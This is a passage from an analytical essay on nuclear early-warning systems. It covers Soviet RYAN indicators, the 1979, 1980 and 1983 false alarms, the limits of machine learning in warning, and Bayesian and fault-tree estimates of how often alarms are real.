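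The retired CIA officer Benjamin Fischer, writing in Schaefer and colleagues' collection, found that the catalogue documents gave the indicators no numerical weights or ranking and didn't show how many would have amounted to a warning. He thinks the KGB based the catalogue on Hitler's surprise invasion in 1941 and on how the Warsaw Pact itself would prepare for war. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they didn't believe it. The reports then alarmed Moscow, which asked for more.

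Soviet intelligence knew about some of these problems. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records a Soviet general's warning against being deceived by the large number of indicators. He wanted to keep only those indispensable to a surprise attack. But he also pointed out that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so an attacker could skip many of the listed preparations. In any such system, the signs that are easiest to observe may be unnecessary for an attack, and the decision to attack may leave no visible trace. The KGB preferred to solve this by obtaining the adversary's secret plans, but Fischer concludes that neither it nor its East German partner had agents who could supply them.

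RYAN's effect on events is uncertain. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that some Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American first strike in 1983, but it could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo. *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (Colom Piella, 2024) argues from East German files that RYAN was not operational until 1984 and so could not have reported an attack during Able Archer, the NATO exercise of November 1983. In February 1983, the KGB had apparently sent its London officers instructions to watch for an attack, so some collection probably began before the central system worked. The National Security Archive notes that some historians call the literature on this war scare an echo chamber that relies on the same scanty evidence. These doubts about RYAN's influence don't affect the flaws in the checklist, which are visible in the document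 itself.

American analysts had similar trouble with Soviet intent. They saw Soviet aircraft in Germany and Poland go on heightened alert and heard Soviet officials talk of war. Two official estimates in 1984 dismissed the talk as propaganda. The board thought the evidence did not justify such confidence. The Soviets might have been bluffing to stop new American missiles, exaggerating the threat for domestic reasons, or preparing for an attack they expected. The board recommended giving each explanation a rough probability and estimating the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Analysts who thought the Soviets probably did not fear an attack could then still advise commanders to avoid provoking such a fear.

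### Can AI predict a launch from preparations?

Machine learning has revived interest in this kind of forecasting. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes American plans to use cyberattacks, sabotage or air strikes "left of launch", meaning before a missile leaves the ground. Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for AI in strategic decision-making, reportedly used one product to make about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate.

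That is 78 per cent, but the figure means little unless we know what the software predicted and how hard the questions were. It is not a success rate for predicting nuclear attacks. By its own account, Rhombus also helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others might have mistaken for nuclear preparations. This would be a valuable use, similar to Sankaran's proposal to have AI look for evidence against an alarm.

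The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, thinks AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context to judge whether a launch is a threat. Giving the software more context would help, but it would not provide correct threat judgments for the software to learn from.

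To train a classifier to recognise intent, engineers would need past cases in which they knew both the preparations and what the leader had decided. They could label North Korean missile tests, because they can check whether the missile took off. But there are no confirmed cases of a government deciding to start a nuclear war with another nuclear-armed state. Conventional invasions could serve as substitutes, but a government planning one has to move a large army, while a nuclear attacker may already have its missiles ready.

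The peaceful cases are hard to label as well. If a country prepared its forces and then did not attack, it may have been conducting an exercise, bluffing, preparing to defend itself, or planning an attack that it abandoned. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews about the 1983 war scare, but historians still disagree about what Soviet leaders believed. An engineer labelling November 1983 for a training set would have to settle that dispute first. Sometimes there is no fixed intention to discover, because leaders are undecided or their decision depends on what the other side does.

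A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If software reports that an attack is likely and the government puts its forces on alert, the adversary may see this and put its own forces on alert. The forecast would then look increasingly accurate. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, adds that AI able to track mobile missiles and submarines reliably could make their owners fear losing them, and so increase the incentive to strike first. Shanahan is a retired US general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

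### When the adversary controls the evidence

An adversary can also create ambiguity deliberately. It can hide a real attack inside a routine exercise, send out decoys, or announce a scientific launch and fire a missile instead. Because a launch notice can be false, notices such as Norway's help most between governments that already have some reason to believe each other.

More sources may not solve the problem if the adversary can influence several of them. Shanahan expects adversaries to use fabricated recordings of leaders and disinformation written by language models to manipulate the indicators used for strategic warning. Learned systems have an extra weakness because an attacker can craft inputs that a neural network misidentifies with high confidence (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*).

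The KGB looked for indicators that would be hard to manipulate. In practice, these tend to be actions too expensive to stage for show, such as sending most of a submarine fleet to sea. But a government that feared a first strike would do the same to protect its submarines. An indicator that is harder to fake gives analysts more confidence that the preparation is real, but doesn't show whether it is for attack or defence.

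Deception can also work against the side that uses it. The FBI told the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that American agencies had sometimes passed military material to Soviet-bloc intelligence through double agents. Some of that material could have suggested that the United States was planning to strike first.

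## What do past false alarms show about dependence on sensor data?

In the best-known American false alarms, in November 1979 and June 1980, the satellites and radars worked correctly and detected no attack. NORAD's own computers generated the false attacks shown on the screens. In the best-known Soviet false alarm, in September 1983, a satellite did detect something, but software mistook it for missiles. Leaders who rely on sensor data therefore also rely on all the computers that process and display it.

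The American cases are well documented because the Senate investigated them and the government has since declassified several memos. For the Soviet case, historians have to use memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because, as Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, documents on Soviet accidents are virtually nonexistent.

### How many alarms were routine?

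After the June 1980 alarms, Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the warning system. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels of emergency conference call. In a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts compare what they see. The four were NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles), the Pentagon's command centre and its backup in Maryland. A threat assessment conference adds senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and crews start taking steps to help the forces survive. A missile attack conference brings in the president.

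| Conferences | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

There were about seven display conferences a day, and about two a week concerned a possible threat. The daily rate of routine conferences nearly tripled in 1980, and Hart and Goldwater don't explain why. Many of these conferences began when a satellite detected heat that resembled a missile's exhaust.

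Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, got a call about it at 4 a.m. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) says he wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left.

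In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during troop training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, wrote that launches there were not unusual. However, the "fan" of one missile, the area where it might land, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

The other two conferences came from faults in NORAD's computers. NORAD told the senators that its computers and communications equipment produced false information perhaps two or three times a year, although nobody had kept records. That would mean three to five faults in 18 months, two of which led to a threat assessment conference, compared with only two of the thousands of sensor events.

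These numbers are small, and staff may have overlooked faults that caused no trouble, but they suggest that computer faults were rare and much harder to dismiss than sensor events. This is probably because a computer fault could show hundreds of missiles at once, while most sensor events involved a single hot spot or object. The numbers don't show how likely any particular alarm is to be real, because that depends on how often attacks occur.

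### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 ballistic missiles. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president or the secretary of defense.

Accounts differ on how far the alert went and how long it lasted. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, citing the New York Times, describes only a low-level alert at missile bases and says officials decided after six minutes that there was no danger. The National Security Archive says NORAD took eight minutes to reach its conclusion.

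Sensor data revealed the error. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the warning centre contacted radar sites and learned that they had detected no attack. Satellite data did not confirm one either. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the outset they had thought the warning was very probably false. They were answering his question about why nobody had told the president, so they had a reason to stress how early they had doubted the warning.

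NORAD was using software that simulated a Soviet attack to test its new computers, and the simulated data somehow passed into the live warning display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes the popular story, in which a technician put a training tape into the wrong computer, as a distortion. Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's commander, reported after a four-month investigation that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether human error, computer error or both had caused it.

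The accident was possible because NORAD was testing software on the same system that it used to watch for an attack. It had asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of money. After the alarm, the government built a separate test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

The Soviet Union had already made a similar mistake. Podvig reports that in January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff in Moscow. A higher command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land.

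### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip failed in the machine that composed them, and the machine began replacing some zeros with 2s at random, so a count of 000 could become 002 or 200.

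NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its officers never saw the false numbers. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained this to President Carter in the memo *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980). NORAD also had no way to see what the other command posts were receiving.

The first sign of trouble came on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the backup centre's showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began to investigate. The first serious alarm came in the early hours of 3 June. The timetable below follows Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), which reconstructs the events from official accounts that do not fully agree.

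| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds |
| 2 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| About 4 | SAC's screen has cleared, and crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
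| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon duty officer calls a missile display conference. Soon a screen shows 220 missiles that have already landed |
| 15 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 24 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
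| 32 to 33 | The conference ends, then SAC's alert |

SAC's bombers and tankers never left their parking places. The president's command plane taxied into position but stayed on the ground.

Hart and Goldwater list three clues that exposed the error. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow any pattern an attack would produce, and different command posts saw different numbers. Air Force staff told them that every command post had recognised the data as false within minutes.

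That makes it hard to see why the alarm lasted half an hour. The senators say the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this far too generous, because NORAD had judged the information false nine minutes earlier and the conference set off new activity, including the take-off in the Pacific. He thinks a checklist that let the operators say they didn't trust the equipment might have helped.

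On 6 June, NORAD ran the same equipment again to reproduce the fault, and the fault recurred. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the backup centre's showed 2,020. Engineers had installed a program to catch a repeat of the error, but it did not detect this one immediately. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again and took 17 minutes to end the alert, even though everyone knew the system was producing false messages.

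The GAO seems to be mistaken in counting this alarm as another threat assessment conference. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo that Odom wrote the same day, says the alarm stayed below that level.

The chip probably caused the alarms, as engineers who examined it concluded, but some details don't fit. Podvig points out that replacing zeros with 2s cannot produce a count of 9,000 missiles or of 6. Brown also told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests.

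Dual phenomenology, the rule that satellites and radar should both report an attack, could not have prevented the false display, because the fault was outside the sensors. RAND, a US research organisation, cites the 1980 chip as an example of this kind of alarm. The rule helped only once people compared the display with the sensor reports. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews on any indication of attack, but after June, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data. NORAD also changed the format of its line-check messages and gave its own officers a screen showing what it was sending.

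According to the memoirs of former CIA director Robert Gates, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no missiles.

The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this episode to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better because that alarm began at about 2.26 a.m. and its missile count reached 2,020, while the November screens showed 1,400. The Archive also quotes a note in which Odom says he monitored the June conference call. Still, the story is Gates's recollection of what Brzezinski told him, so its details are much less certain than the timetable above.

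### September 1983: sunlight on a new satellite

The Soviet Union's early-warning satellites entered formal service in December 1982. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computer at their command centre south of Moscow reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) puts the total at five.

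The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But operators could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, and it did not confirm a launch. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported to the next command centre that the alarm was false. Physics Today reports that the ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

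A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. Forden and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, which they call a guess. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the stray sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, a missile field in Montana and the satellite could line up. High clouds would then reflect sunlight into the sensor, with little air above them to absorb it. As different clouds caught the light, the computer would report one launch after another.

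This is consistent with what the commission reportedly found, and with an apparent Soviet change a year later, when a satellite in a different orbit began viewing the same fields from another angle. American engineers had met a similar problem in October 1960, when echoes from the moon registered on a radar in Greenland as dozens of missiles.

Petrov gave several reasons for his judgment. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely despite the tension that autumn, and he expected any American attack to involve far more than a few missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that false alarms happened.

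Podvig, who co-wrote the 2000 article, now thinks the popular story that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is exaggerated. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. The computer had apparently sent the alarm automatically up the chain of command as far as the General Staff, and officers at three higher levels would have assessed it. Podvig finds no evidence that any of them were preparing to treat it as real.

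Even if they had, they would at most have sent a "preliminary command". In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command opened the channels for one. The leadership would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. Podvig writes that launch on warning was not the main Soviet option, although many people assume the Soviet Union planned for it as the United States did. He is describing procedures, though, and frightened leaders might not have followed them. Petrov's report was still valuable because it gave the officers above him a correct assessment along with the alarm.

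### What stopped the alarms

In each false alarm, someone looked at data that had not passed through the faulty part. In November 1979, staff asked the radar sites what they saw. In June 1980, officers compared NORAD's numbers with displays fed directly by the sensors. Petrov's crew had the satellite picture as well as the computer's warning. Both came from the same satellite system, so the picture could be used to check the algorithm but would have been less useful if the sensors had been faulty.

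The size of the apparent attack was a less reliable clue. It helped Petrov, but it would not have helped in November 1979, when the simulation showed the kind of massive attack that American planners feared. A small attack can also be real, which is why a single Norwegian rocket alarmed Russian officers in 1995.

Political context is even harder to rely on. The Union of Concerned Scientists says tensions were low in November 1979, which made people sceptical of the alarm, but the National Security Archive says relations had already worsened over the previous year. In autumn 1983, Petrov thought a surprise attack was unlikely, while the KGB was telling its officers abroad to look for signs of one.

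People also disagree about how dangerous the American alarms were. Hart and Goldwater insist that the United States was nowhere near unleashing nuclear war in June 1980, but the GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators are probably right about a launch, since no alarm led to a missile attack conference. But nobody knows what the same faults would have led to in a crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues, according to the National Security Archive, that officials might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment.

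In an autumn 1979 memo, which the National Security Archive has published, Odom argued against firing the land-based missiles on electronic warning because the warning systems were "just not good enough".

Repeated false alarms could also lead people to ignore a real one, as Brown feared. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers who had coped well with erroneous data could have recognised a real attack that followed it. An adversary might create that situation by feeding false data into the system before attacking.

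### What a learned system might have done

This comparison is the author's own analysis and is not based on any test with the original data. It assumes each system had a well-built machine-learning tool at the point where the error appeared.

A classifier that examined the content of the November 1979 data would probably have classified it as an attack. Engineers had designed the simulation to look like a real attack, so the missiles would have had plausible numbers, speeds and launch sites. The classifier's confidence might even have been higher than in a real attack, because nobody has recorded one and the training examples would have had to come from simulations, perhaps from the same software.

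Checking where the data came from would have been more useful. Engineers could label all test data, or write a rule that flags any track without a matching report from a radar or satellite. Neither requires machine learning. A machine-learning program that combined all the sources might also detect the mismatch if it received the sensor reports separately. It would find no mismatch if the simulation supplied false radar and satellite reports that agreed with each other.

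The June 1980 numbers are a better case for machine learning. An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and flags anything different. It would easily flag a count that jumps from 2 to 200 in 18 seconds, disappears and comes back as 2,020. Engineers would have had to install the detector at SAC and the Pentagon, because the data on NORAD's own screens were normal. It might also have caught the 6 June error sooner than the program written after 3 June did, because it can flag errors that nobody has described in advance.

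However, a detector trained on these messages would also flag any genuine warning, because in ordinary operation they always showed zero missiles. The flag could prompt officers to check the line, but blocking the message might suppress the only warning of a real attack.

NORAD chose a simpler method called a cyclic redundancy check. The sending computer calculates a short number from the message's contents and attaches it to the message. The receiving computer repeats the calculation, and if the results differ, the message changed on the way. This catches nearly all corruption that happens after the first calculation. It also lets a genuine attack warning through, because it tests only whether the message has changed.

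The 1983 alarm is a case of distribution shift, where a system receives data unlike those it was trained on. The autumn equinox that September was the first since the satellites formally entered service, so a classifier trained on earlier recordings would have had few or no examples of this reflection. A sudden bright source over a missile field would have resembled a launch more than it resembled most of the harmless examples, and the classifier could easily have given it a high score.

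A learned system might still have done better than the Soviet algorithm. Petrov's crew did not see a launch in the satellite picture, so the picture probably contained information that the algorithm missed and that a classifier trained on such pictures might have used. Engineers could also have added the September recordings to the training data. By 2000, according to Forden and colleagues, Russia had more than 15 years of data on natural phenomena like this reflection. Training on those data would help a system recognize the next reflection of the same kind, but the first one would remain the hardest to recognize.

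Testing today's language models on the Petrov case would prove little. Their training data almost certainly includes the story and its ending, so a correct answer could come from memory.

Podvig worries about how people would respond to an AI program's assessment. In June 1980, operators gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers even though the sensor displays showed no attack. He asks what they would have done if a sophisticated AI program had assessed the whole situation. Calling NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the program reached its result. In 1979, the warning centre could ask a radar site whether it saw any missiles and get a clear answer. Any program that merges the sensor feeds into one assessment should still let officers see each feed separately and ask the radar sites what they see.

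## How likely is it that an alarm is real?

Every known warning of a nuclear missile attack has been false. That record does not by itself give the chance that the next one is real, because the answer also depends on the base rate, meaning how often attacks happen. Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the reliability of the sensors:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

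The vertical bar means "given". P(attack) is the prior, the probability of an attack before anyone looks at the sensors. P(alarm) is the chance of any alarm, true or false, so it equals P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack). The result is the share of alarms that come from real attacks.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack is 0.1% a year, or about 1.1 in 10 million in any hour. Suppose also that a satellite system detects 99% of attacks and gives one false alarm per 10,000 hours, or about one every 14 months.

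That false-alarm rate is close to a historical one. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses American records from 1977 to 1983, which show two threat assessment conferences in each of three years and none in the other four. That is six conferences in seven years, or about one per 10,200 hours.

If satellites were the only sensor, they would raise about one real alarm and 876 false ones over 1,000 years, so a single alarm would be real about 0.1% of the time. The alarm is still strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds of an attack by 9,900 (0.99 divided by 0.0001). But the odds were so low beforehand that an attack remains very unlikely.

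**Two independent sensors.** If a radar system with the same figures were added, and its errors were independent of the satellites' errors, both systems would give a false alarm in the same hour once in 10,000 × 10,000 hours, or about every 11,400 years. Real attacks, which come every 1,000 years on average, would set off both systems 98% of the time. Real double alarms would outnumber false ones by about 11 to 1, so about 92% of double alarms would be real.

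**A shared cause.** Suppose instead that each system is as reliable as before, but 1% of its false alarms have a cause that also sets off the other system, such as a fault in a computer that handles both. There would then be a false double alarm about every 113 years, and only about 10% of double alarms would be real.

If a crisis made an attack 100 times as likely, about 1.1 in 100,000 in any hour, and the shared cause of false alarms remained, a double alarm would be real about 92% of the time. The crisis would make real double alarms about 100 times as common, which cancels the similar increase in false ones from the shared cause.

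In the example, confirmation by a second sensor (dual phenomenology) changes an alarm from almost certainly false to probably real, but a small overlap between the two sensors' errors removes most of that gain. In a crisis, the same data can justify much more confidence that the alarm is real, but only if the leader has judged the danger of the crisis correctly.

The American system has apparently not always kept sensor data separate from the political situation. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's 1993 account, which says NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Any two of the three could justify a high-confidence warning, so a crisis plus one false alarm might have been enough. In the example, a single alarm during the crisis would be real only about 10% of the time. Intelligence would deserve the same weight as a sensor only if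 it multiplied the odds of an attack by 9,900, as a sensor alarm does, and few signs of preparation could do that. Blair adds that in a crisis NORAD could count an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it.

### How AI could remove the independence

Two warnings based on different physics are still not independent if they share a later step. *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine*, a 2018 set of slides from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, summarises a 1987 analysis by Carter in which redundant sensors are very unlikely to give false reports on the same day unless they share a way of failing.

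If a single model combined the satellite and radar data and gave false alarms as often as one sensor in the example, its alarms would be real 0.1% of the time. An officer who read one of its alarms as two sensors agreeing might believe it was 92% likely to be real.

Two separate models can also fail together. Suppose engineers train one classifier on satellite data and another on radar data, but take all the examples of attacks from the same simulator. If the simulator's designers forgot that some space launches follow missile-like paths, both classifiers might mistake the same launch for an attack. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the neural networks then in wide use were commonly vulnerable to deliberately misleading inputs, with no known solution. That doesn't show that one trick would fool both a satellite model and a radar model, and there seems to be no public measurement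 of how often such models fail together.

If just 0.1% of false alarms had a shared cause, a double alarm in peacetime would be real only about half the time. If 10% did, it would be real about 1% of the time. Engineers could not learn the share of false alarms with a common cause from operating experience, because even if it were 1%, they would wait more than a century, on average, to see one. They would have to look for common faults by examining the design and running artificial tests.

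This limits what Falcone's proposal to screen out false sensor reports could achieve. Suppose a classifier removed nine in ten of each sensor's separate false alarms but none of the shared ones. A single alarm would then be real about 1% of the time instead of 0.1%, and operators would see far fewer alarms. A double alarm would still be real only about 10% of the time. If the classifier added a shared error, double alarms would become less trustworthy even though the total number of false alarms had fallen.

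Combining the data is still useful because a program that checks whether the radar track continues the path the satellite recorded can reject two unrelated errors that coincide. Engineers could keep both this benefit and an independent check by also sending each sensor's data to officers through a second route that bypasses the fusion program and anything trained with it.

### Which mistake is worse?

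*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Navy lieutenant's master's thesis, applies the trade-off between false positives and false negatives to the decision to launch. The United States could fail to retaliate when it is under attack, or retaliate when it is not. Marsh writes that it cannot make one error less likely without making the other more likely, which is true as long as the sensors and software stay the same.

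A government that requires alarms from two sensors instead of one sets a higher threshold for acting. In the example with independent errors, a government that acts on an alarm from either sensor would miss 0.01% of attacks and have a false alarm about every seven months. Waiting for both would reduce false alarms to one every 11,400 years, but the government would then miss 2% of attacks.

Many writers treat launch on warning and launch under attack as the same, but Barrett and colleagues use this difference to distinguish them. They define launch on warning as needing evidence from one kind of sensor and launch under attack as needing evidence from both. They assume that the United States and Russia require both kinds of evidence in calm periods but would accept one in a crisis. Marsh concluded that accidental nuclear war was not very probable with a policy of launch under attack but significantly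 more likely with launch on warning.

The best threshold for launching depends on how bad each error would be. If a government thinks a mistaken launch would be nine times as bad as failing to launch before a real attack lands, it should launch only if the chance that the attack is real is above 90%. If it thinks failing to launch would be nine times as bad as a mistaken launch, the threshold falls to 10%.

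A country with submarines safely at sea should therefore set a higher threshold than one that could lose its whole force. Even for the more vulnerable country, a threshold as low as 10% is hard to defend except as a deterrent, because launching early does not stop the incoming warheads and a mistaken launch starts a nuclear war that would probably destroy the country that launched.

Richter and Tom cite Lora Saalman, a specialist in Chinese nuclear policy, for the finding that Chinese analysts worry more about missed attacks. In *Fear of False Negatives*, Saalman calls her review of the Chinese writings preliminary and says that most of the research concerns modest improvements to existing military equipment.

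Saalman explained the worry about a "false negative" in an interview with Gady (2018), *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China’s Nuclear Strategy*. She used the term to mean China failing to anticipate an attack and respond quickly enough, perhaps because another country had developed a new weapon. This is broader than a sensor missing a missile. A more sensitive classifier would help with detection but would not make China's missiles harder to destroy. She also said Chinese planners recognise the danger of a false positive, especially if someone feeds false information into their systems.

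Later Chinese writing on AI in early warning is mixed. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, describes a 2022 article by an academic at Dalian Maritime University who thought AI could make early warning more reliable and misjudgment less likely. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* reports a continuing debate in China over the vulnerabilities of using AI to process warning data. This writing doesn't show what threshold the Chinese military uses.

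Horowitz and colleagues expect states to accept riskier automation if they fear losing their ability to retaliate. If that expectation is right, the governments most likely to adopt AI warning early would also be the most inclined to set its threshold low. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) adds that a state afraid of falling behind in AI might adopt launch on warning, which would lower its threshold further.

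### How far can the arithmetic be trusted?

One objection is that nobody knows the prior, meaning the probability of an attack before the alarm is taken into account. *What Are the Odds* (2013), in the Nonproliferation Review, argues that classical statistics are woefully inadequate with so little data. Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, mentions guesses from 0.01% to 1% or more for the annual chance that humanity wipes itself out, though that is a different event from a missile attack on one country. According to RAND, the United States does not appear to use any method consistently to assess the risk of a nuclear war started by mistake.

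The table repeats the example with different priors. Each entry is the chance that an alarm is real.

| Chance of attack per year | One sensor | Two independent sensors | Two sensors, 1% of false alarms shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 53% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 99% | 53% |
| 10% (the crisis rate) | 10% | 99.9% | 92% |

Despite the uncertainty, an alarm from one sensor in peacetime is almost certainly false for any prior probability of attack up to 1% a year. But if one cause can trigger false alarms in both sensors, a double alarm in peacetime could be anything from almost certainly false to slightly more likely real than not. A leader cannot find out which row of the table to use by improving the sensors.

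In a crisis, an alarm may be more likely to be real than the last row suggests. Someone who expected a 10% chance of attack during the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would have had a prior about 2,800 times the example's peacetime figure. With that prior, a single alarm would have had about a three in four chance of being real.

In *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck treat these probabilities as degrees of belief and accept that the figures may be "fuzzy" when there is little evidence. They ask how much this uncertainty about the probability itself should matter to a prudent decision-maker. Two advisers could both say "50%", one because the evidence is balanced and the other because he has no idea what the prior is. The second has a stronger reason to wait for more evidence, if there is time.

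Duty officers do not calculate probabilities, but they use priors informally, as Petrov did in 1983 when he judged a surprise attack unlikely. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) notes that Soviet leaders also thought an attack out of the blue unlikely, though they were prepared to strike first if they thought an American attack was imminent. Procedures contain priors too, since a rule that accepts a warning from one sensor in a crisis makes sense only if attacks are much more likely then. A trained classifier also contains a prior, because its scores partly reflect how many of its training examples were attacks.

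An alarm is worth checking urgently even if it has only a 0.1% chance of being real, although that chance is far too low to justify a launch.

The example treats every alarm alike, and this is the objection that changes the numbers most. A satellite glitch may produce one bright spot, but it is very unlikely to produce 300 tracks that rise from known missile fields, follow plausible paths and appear on radar when expected. If the sensors' own displays showed a large, coherent attack, that would be much stronger evidence than a single track, and the chance that the attack was real could be high even in peacetime.

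This is less reassuring on a display that receives processed data, as the simulated attack of November 1979 showed. Suppose test data reached live screens once every 50 years and a real mass attack came once every 1,000 years. Before anyone checked the sensors, a mass attack shown on those screens would have only about a 5% chance of being real.

The most independent confirmation of an attack would be a nuclear explosion. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes sensors that detect the explosion's distinctive flash, a different physical signal from a rocket's exhaust. But waiting for an explosion means giving up the option to launch under attack.

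### Models of accidental nuclear war

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real. Other models estimate how often a false alarm would lead to war, which also depends on how people respond.

Marsh criticised the early models for leaving those people out. Bereanu's model assumed that a false alarm in the American warning system would automatically trigger an American launch, which would set off the Soviet warning system and then a Soviet launch. Sennott and Crissey's model treated retaliation as automatic if staff could not resolve an alarm in time, and it counted every missile display conference as a false alarm. Marsh replied that the number of these conferences had risen partly because the sensors had become more sensitive, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs had changed the criteria for calling one.

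Barrett and colleagues include more of the steps by using a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to cause a failure. In their tree, a false alarm must become serious enough to reach a leader, who must then decide to launch. They assume that false alarms occur at random with a constant average rate. They ran the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs from a range of values.

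In the model, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y), where y is the average number of minutes staff take to resolve an alarm. The most likely value for y is 3.5. The model's most likely figure for Russia's decision time when facing an apparent intercontinental attack in a crisis is 16 minutes, which would leave only about 1% of alarms unresolved. An apparent attack from a nearby submarine would allow almost no time, so nearly all alarms would remain unresolved.

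The article's preprint gives these estimates of the annual chance that the United States or Russia launches in response to a false alarm:

| Assumption | Median | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods or crises | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders might launch only in crises | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

The ranges are more informative than the averages. The top of the first range is 350 times the bottom, and the top of the second is 5,000 times the bottom. Barrett and colleagues advise giving less weight to specific values than to ranges and trends. For example, the median in the first row falls from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries credibly keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which gives leaders more time.

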